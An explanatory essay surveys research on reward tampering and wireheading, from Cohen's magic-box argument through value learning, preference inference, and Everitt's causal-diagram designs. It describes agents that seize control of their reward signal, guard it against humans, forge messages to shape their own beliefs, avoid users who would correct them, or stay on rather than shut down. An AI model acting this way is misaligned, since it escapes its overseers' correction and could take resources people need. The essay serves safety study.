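Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent can never tell from its rewards alone whether its goal is what the rewards stand for or the rewards themselves. Their main example assumes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

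Two hypotheses fit every reward the agent has received so far. Under the state hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box, so the agent should improve the world. Under the signal hypothesis, the reward equals the number the camera sees, so the agent should control what is in front of the camera.

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict every reward equally well, so the prior alone sets their odds. If the signal hypothesis is $j$ bits shorter, the odds stay at $2^j$ to 1 in its favour, however many rewards the agent observes. Each hypothesis has to specify where in the world to read a number, and which hypothesis is shorter can depend on the reference machine.

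The agent can test the state hypothesis against the signal hypothesis by holding up a sheet of paper between the box and the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.8 and the paper has a 1 written on it. The state hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.8 and the signal hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, which is the only possible result because the program always reads the number from the camera. Bayes' rule then eliminates the state hypothesis. A longer version of it still fits the result: the reward equals the number on the box unless there is paper in the way. But this version also predicts a reward of 1 for holding up the paper, so it gives the agent the same reason to do so.

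The agent values this test because the result could change what it does. Suppose honest work keeps the box at 0.8, and the test costs one step of work. If the signal hypothesis is true, the agent can then gain 0.2 on every later step by controlling the picture. With $N$ steps ahead of it, the test is worthwhile when

$$0.2\,N\,\frac{2^j}{2^j+1}>0.8,\qquad\text{or}\qquad N>4\,(1+2^{-j})$$

| Length of the signal hypothesis | Its probability | Steps ahead that make the test worthwhile |
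|---|---|---|
| 4 bits shorter | 0.94 | more than 4.25 |
| Equal | 0.5 | more than 8 |
| 10 bits longer | about 0.001 | about 4,100 |
| 20 bits longer | about one in a million | about 4.2 million |
| 1,000 bits longer | about $10^{-301}$ | about $4\times10^{301}$ |

A prior that favours the intended goal by 20 bits gives little protection, since an agent that acts a hundred times a second takes 4.2 million steps in less than twelve hours. A prior that favours it by 1,000 bits would be enough. These numbers are illustrative, but the protection depends on the strength of the prior, the utility the agent gives up to run the test, and how long the agent will keep acting.

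### What the argument assumes

Cohen discusses six assumptions in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The first four lead the agent to run the test, and the other two make the result dangerous.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | A narrow task that a trained system can do without such reasoning |
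| It plans rationally and runs tests that are worth their cost | An agent that somebody has deliberately designed to plan differently |
| It has no strong prior bias towards the intended goal | A chess program |
| It can run the test cheaply | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | An agent that can't affect anything outside a sealed room |
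| It would beat less capable opponents who tried to stop it | Cohen offers no exception |

For a chess program, the state hypothesis is that winning brings reward. The signal hypothesis takes far more bits because it has to describe a planet with a computer on it that scores the games, and it is hard to see how the program could test it by moving pawns. An agent that works in the real world has to model computers and cameras anyway, so for that agent the signal hypothesis takes few extra bits.

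Designers might try to lengthen the signal hypothesis. During training, they could cover the camera themselves and press a button to mark the resulting rewards as invalid. The state hypothesis would stay the same, but the signal hypothesis would become "the number the camera sees, unless somebody has pressed the button". Cohen would like researchers to find out whether many such additions could make the agent disregard the signal hypothesis. In the example above, if the two hypotheses start at equal length, 40 extra bits would make the test worthwhile only for an agent with more than four trillion steps ahead of it. But one button adds only a few bits, and it gives the agent a new part of the signal to control.

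A short horizon makes the test less attractive, because one lost step is a larger share of the future the agent cares about. Cohen thinks an agent that values only the next hour's rewards is unlikely to try to take over the world, but he warns that designers must consider how long the agent would need to break the clock that ends the hour. In another of his proposals, the agent shares a sealed room with its operator, can only display text, and values only the rewards it receives before the door opens. It might manipulate the operator into giving high rewards, but it would gain nothing from what the operator did after leaving. The agent could still learn from earlier sessions.

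Without such limits, an agent that has accepted the signal hypothesis will try to keep the camera pointed at a 1 forever. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter's summary of the argument in The Conversation, lists asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the threats the agent would guard against. Capping the reward at 1 doesn't stop this, because the agent can still make the reward more certain. Cohen's example is a plan that raises its chance of full reward for the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. The gain is tiny, but the agent has no better use for the energy the plan takes, which people need to grow food.

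People could use other artificial agents as guards. Cohen replies that if the guards also wanted reward, the advanced agent could offer to secure their rewards too, and they would have no reason to refuse. An agent convinced of the state hypothesis might also seek power, to keep the world good, but at least the box would correctly measure whether it was succeeding.

The last two assumptions, which are about physics and the agent's capabilities, don't follow from expected utility or a simplicity prior. An ideal agent with only a few possible actions might accept the signal hypothesis and be unable to act on it.

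### Systems that need not pursue reward

Alex Turner and others object that a trained system does not necessarily aim at reward. Training uses reward to select and adjust a system from outside, and the system may never represent reward. The interviewer on Hear This Idea compares this to breeding dogs. If a breeder picks the dog that does best at a task from each litter, the descendants may do the task very well, but none of them has learned that it is part of a selection process.

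Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must find out what counts as success in each game, so it has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. The agent could tamper with whatever observation it uses. Cohen says that a system whose goal is simply to win at chess, and which never looks for such evidence, can also be described as having an enormous prior bias towards the state hypothesis.

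The interviewer also raises the example of evolution, which selected people for having descendants without making most of them care about that directly. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and can test traits only on real lives, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. He says a training algorithm with a model of the world can test a system in imagined situations and correct it before those situations arise.

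The objection doesn't apply to AIXI, because the reward is part of its formula. It is serious for trained systems, because nothing guarantees that training produces an agent that reasons about the source of its reward. Cohen's answer is convincing for systems that must discover new goals while operating, but less convincing for a system that learned a fixed goal during training and does well without revising it.

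### Learning a utility function

Designers could also tell the agent from the start that its observations are only evidence about the goal. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed a "value learner", which has a probability distribution over utility functions as well as over worlds. In symbols, it picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

where $h$ runs over the complete histories that might follow from its past, and $P(U\mid h)$ is the probability it would give to the utility function $U$ after that history.

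The essay *Value learners and wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that delivers a sandwich either to its owner's workplace or to their home. Suppose the drone thinks there is a 60% chance that the owner wants the sandwich at work. The right delivery is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and sending a message to ask subtracts 0.05. If the drone asks and follows the answer, it gets 0.95, compared with an expected 0.6 for flying straight to the workplace. The drone prefers asking only because it judges each future by what it would believe by then. If it judged every future by its present 60–40 beliefs, it would value deliveries to work at 0.6 and deliveries home at 0.4. Asking would then seem worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.47, which is less than 0.6, so it wouldn't ask.

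Judging actions by future beliefs can give an agent a reason to manipulate those beliefs. Suppose flying to the workplace lowers utility by an extra 0.3, and the designers wrote the rule "the owner wants the sandwich wherever the reply names". Asking honestly now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.77. Forging a reply that names the home yields 0.95 after the same 0.05 deduction, so the drone forges one. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) mentions a similar case, in which an algorithm is supposed to ask a user for a password but is indirectly rewarded when the user enters it correctly, so it has an incentive to give the user the password.

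The paper introduces the term "uninfluenceable" for learning that the agent cannot manipulate, and compares such learning to Bayesian updating. A drone that understood where the forged reply came from would ignore it, because a message the drone wrote itself carries no information about the owner. If the drone asks honestly, it expects to become certain of "home" 40% of the time and certain of "work" the rest, so its average belief in "home" stays at 40%. Forging a reply under the bad rule would raise that belief to 100% every time.

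*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* applies the same idea to rewards. Its agent treats each reward as evidence about a utility function, and a constraint based on the agent's own beliefs removes the incentive to tamper. The designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering.

Value learning still needs a rule that connects evidence to goals. If the designers leave that rule to a simplicity prior, a version of the two hypotheses from the magic box arises again. Cohen considers an agent that watches recordings of people's actions and tries to infer their purpose. People may have acted for the good results. But every recorded action also put a human-like action into the agent's memory, and the agent might conclude that this was the purpose. It would then try to secure the recording machine. Cohen thinks the intended explanation may have a somewhat better chance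 here than with rewards.

### Telling a person's goals from their mistakes

An agent that knows what a person would do in every situation may still be unable to infer the person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which includes all of the person's biases and converts $R$ into a policy $\pi$, so that $p(R)=\pi$. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly the person's policy.

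A woman watches television every evening. All the explanations in the table fit her behaviour perfectly, but they imply very different ways of helping her.

| How she plans | What she wants | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensibly, except that she gives in to temptation | To be healthy | Help her exercise |
| Her wants have no effect on her actions | Nothing | Anything |
| She always does what she wants most at that moment | To do exactly what she does | Keep things as they are |
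| She always does what she wants least at that moment | To do anything else | Stop her from doing what she does |
| The first planner in reverse | To be ill | Make her ill |

An agent that cannot rule out any of these explanations has no safe policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, for every policy, some reward function makes that policy's shortfall at least half the worst possible.

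A simplicity prior does not rule out the middle three explanations, because they are about as short as an explanation can be. In any explanation, the planner and reward function together determine the policy, so describing them takes at least about $K(\pi)$ bits, the length of the policy's shortest description. The middle three need only the policy plus a few fixed instructions, such as "reward her for following it". The last explanation is the first with two minus signs added, so those two are nearly the same length.

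Two explanations of nearly equal length can still have very unequal probabilities. If the reversed explanation takes 10 more bits, the prior favours the sensible one by 1,024 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann count lengths as comparable when they differ by less than some constant, which allows such odds. But the odds could favour either explanation in a different language, and nothing in the woman's behaviour could correct them.

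They also conjecture, for three reasons, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. A sensible explanation must contain a lot of detail about biases, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, so the explanation has to include many choices that behaviour doesn't settle. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method and haven't found one.

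A critic replied in a forum post that the same argument would discredit the search for laws of physics. One can describe everything that ever happens as the result of laws acting on initial conditions. One could also leave the initial conditions empty and have a single law that lists every event, or put every event in the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. These degenerate theories can use the shortest description of events, so they are almost as short as any theory could be. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

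The critic mainly argued that a long explanation may still be the shortest available. The shortest way to generate the woman's behaviour may be to describe her real goals and biases and calculate what she would do. The degenerate explanations would then have to contain this sensible one plus a few extra bits, so the prior would give the sensible one slightly more weight.

One of the paper's authors answered that a sensible explanation determines both the woman's behaviour and how far each of her decisions falls short of her goals, which varies with the situation in a complicated way. Under the degenerate explanations, this shortfall is the same everywhere. The sensible explanation must therefore be long enough to produce both the behaviour and the pattern of mistakes. The critic objected that this assumes the point at issue, since a program that already generates behaviour from goals and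 biases needs no extra length to produce the pattern of mistakes. The author thought this possible but unlikely, because nobody has found a simple way to derive the mistakes from the behaviour.

The disagreement about length is unresolved, but another participant identified an important difference from physics. The explanations of the woman all predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, so someone who only wants predictions can use any of them. A helper, however, needs to know which part of the explanation to serve and which part to correct. With the magic box, the agent could at least run an experiment, but no experiment on the woman's behaviour could separate these explanations.

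Asking her doesn't solve the problem either. She may say that she would exercise if she were more rational, which seems to favour the first explanation. But her statement is also behaviour, and the agent must assume something about her honesty and self-knowledge to use it as evidence about her goals. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. They conclude that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, and that designers would have to give an agent some of them.

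### Mistaking a means for the end

The agent's assumptions about why people make their choices have to be accurate. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study the common mistake of treating a means as an end when learning goals from choices. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

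The paper illustrates the danger with a three-state world. The agent usually waits in a common state, which gives reward 0. If it tries to move on, it has a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step of reaching an intermediate state, which gives −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and then sends it back to the common state.

The value of a state is the future reward one can expect from it, relative to the long-run average. The intermediate state has a high value because the goal is one step away, although its own reward is negative. Marklund and colleagues consider a learned reward function that mixes the true reward $r$ with the value $V_*$:

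$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta\,V_*$$

apart from changes of scale or a constant shift, which don't affect the agent's choices. The following figures are for $M=20$, $\varepsilon=1/15$ and $\beta=0.2$, with values measured relative to the common state:

| Policy | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep returning to the goal | 1.12 | 1.31 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
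| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 2.55 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward reaches the intermediate state and stays there forever, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. With these numbers, this happens whenever $\beta$ is above about 0.13. With $M=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=1/1{,}000$, a $\beta$ of about 0.002 is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove in general that, however small the mixture, the agent gets stuck if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough.

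They also prove that an ordinary method of learning rewards can produce the mistake in full. People say which of two short episodes they prefer, and the method fits a reward on the assumption that they compare only the rewards inside each episode. Suppose people also consider how promising the final state is. If each pair consists of single moves from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals $V_*$ plus a constant. The agent again stays in the intermediate state, provided $M$ is slightly above 1 when $\varepsilon$ is small. More data doesn't help, because the method's assumption about how people choose is wrong.

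The result that the learned reward equals $V_*$ plus a constant holds in any world with finitely many states and actions. The proofs that the agent gets stuck cover only the three-state world, and the paper reports no new experiments. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever the goal is hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding state is easy to revisit. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that has learned to value short periods in which patients resist their compulsions. Curing a patient would end these periods, so the therapist might keep producing short ones and never move on to longer ones. An agent whose real goal was to shut itself down might stay on to keep collecting reward for preparing to shut down.

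### Removing the incentive to tamper

Designers can also change how the agent uses its reward function. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use cause-and-effect diagrams to compare several designs. An agent can have an incentive to influence something, such as its own reward function, only if a path of arrows in the diagram leads from one of its actions through that thing to its reward. Even when there is such a path, the agent may not have the incentive.

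The main example is a grid where the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent starts with a reward function that favours rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain squares.

| Design | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Changes the function to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
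| Judges the future by its present reward function, and plans for possible changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges the future by its present reward function, and plans as if it would never change | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence about the intended reward function | Visits the user as soon as possible and collects diamonds |
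| Uses the function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The agent that avoids the user protects its present goal, for the same reason that Hibbard's agent refuses to replace its utility function. This protection is useful if the goal is right and harmful if it is wrong. The agent that plans as if nothing will change accepts corrections, but it doesn't prepare for them.

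The agent that looks for evidence has a reason to seek out the user and might interrogate them by force. It also depends on a rule its designers wrote for how the user's words or actions relate to the intended goal. If the rule is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. An agent that uses a safe policy for comparison may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under that policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two designs, so that the agent learns its reward function from evidence but plans as if the learning method would never change. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the method without the agent resisting.

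All of this assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other machines can read the function, the agent may want to change it to persuade them to cooperate.

The agent might also falsify the reward function's input instead of changing the function itself. In a second version of the grid, it can add false diamonds to its own field of view. Everitt and colleagues consider basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the hidden state, an idea they trace to Hibbard. False diamonds then bring no reward if the agent believes they are false, but the reward function must be able to interpret those beliefs correctly. A reward that depends on the whole history can also work. In the simplest case, the agent receives reward only while it follows one approved policy, but designers who knew that policy could program it directly.

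These designs avoid the magic box problem because the designers supply a reward function or a rule for interpreting evidence, so the agent doesn't have to guess whether the signal is the goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that specifying a good reward function remains a separate problem.

Another approach keeps the agent close to what people do. Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" imitates a person but selects from the best few per cent of what that person might do. Cohen points out that this can fail when the imitator is uncertain. Suppose the imitator gives a strange plan a one-in-a-million chance only because it cannot rule it out, and the quantilizer selects from the best trillionth of the possibilities. If the strange plan has the highest expected reward, the quantilizer chooses it, because the plan's probability is greater than one in a trillion. Cohen suggests an imitator that considers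 only actions it is confident a person would take, and otherwise asks for another demonstration.

### Tests on trained systems

Marklund and colleagues discuss agents trained in 2018 to play Atari games using reward functions learned from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung and never finished the level. In Private Eye, it moved back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding and didn't catch him. An ideal agent with the same reward functions would have no reason to achieve a higher true score, because the fault lay in the rewards, not in the planning.

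Other researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, many agents ignored it and ran to the end. The researchers suggested that "keep moving right" was a simple rule in terms of the agent's actions. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels cut the failures to about a third. In a maze whose prize was always in the top right corner, agents learned to go to the corner, although one reader thought that rule considerably more complex than "keep moving right".

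An ideal agent would respond to that 2% differently. If it reached the end of even one level without the coin and got no reward, it would reject the hypothesis that reaching the end is enough to earn the reward. If the coin never moved during training, the agent would keep both hypotheses and test them when it first saw the coin elsewhere, as long as it could still observe its reward. The CoinRun result is therefore evidence about how neural networks generalise, and only weak evidence about a Bayesian agent with a simplicity prior.

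RAMBO, a system by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes, is a trained counterpart to the pessimistic agent. One neural network chooses actions to maximise reward, while a model of the environment is trained to minimise that reward and still fit the recorded data fairly well. Cohen thinks it plausible that a much larger version could be both safe and more capable than people. But the published tests used fixed sets of past data, so they don't show what such an agent would do if it could reach its own reward signal.

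The Atari and CoinRun experiments don't test the signal hypothesis either, because the agents did nothing to reach the programs that calculated their scores. Everitt and colleagues note, however, that some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, which a capable enough agent could use to set its own score.
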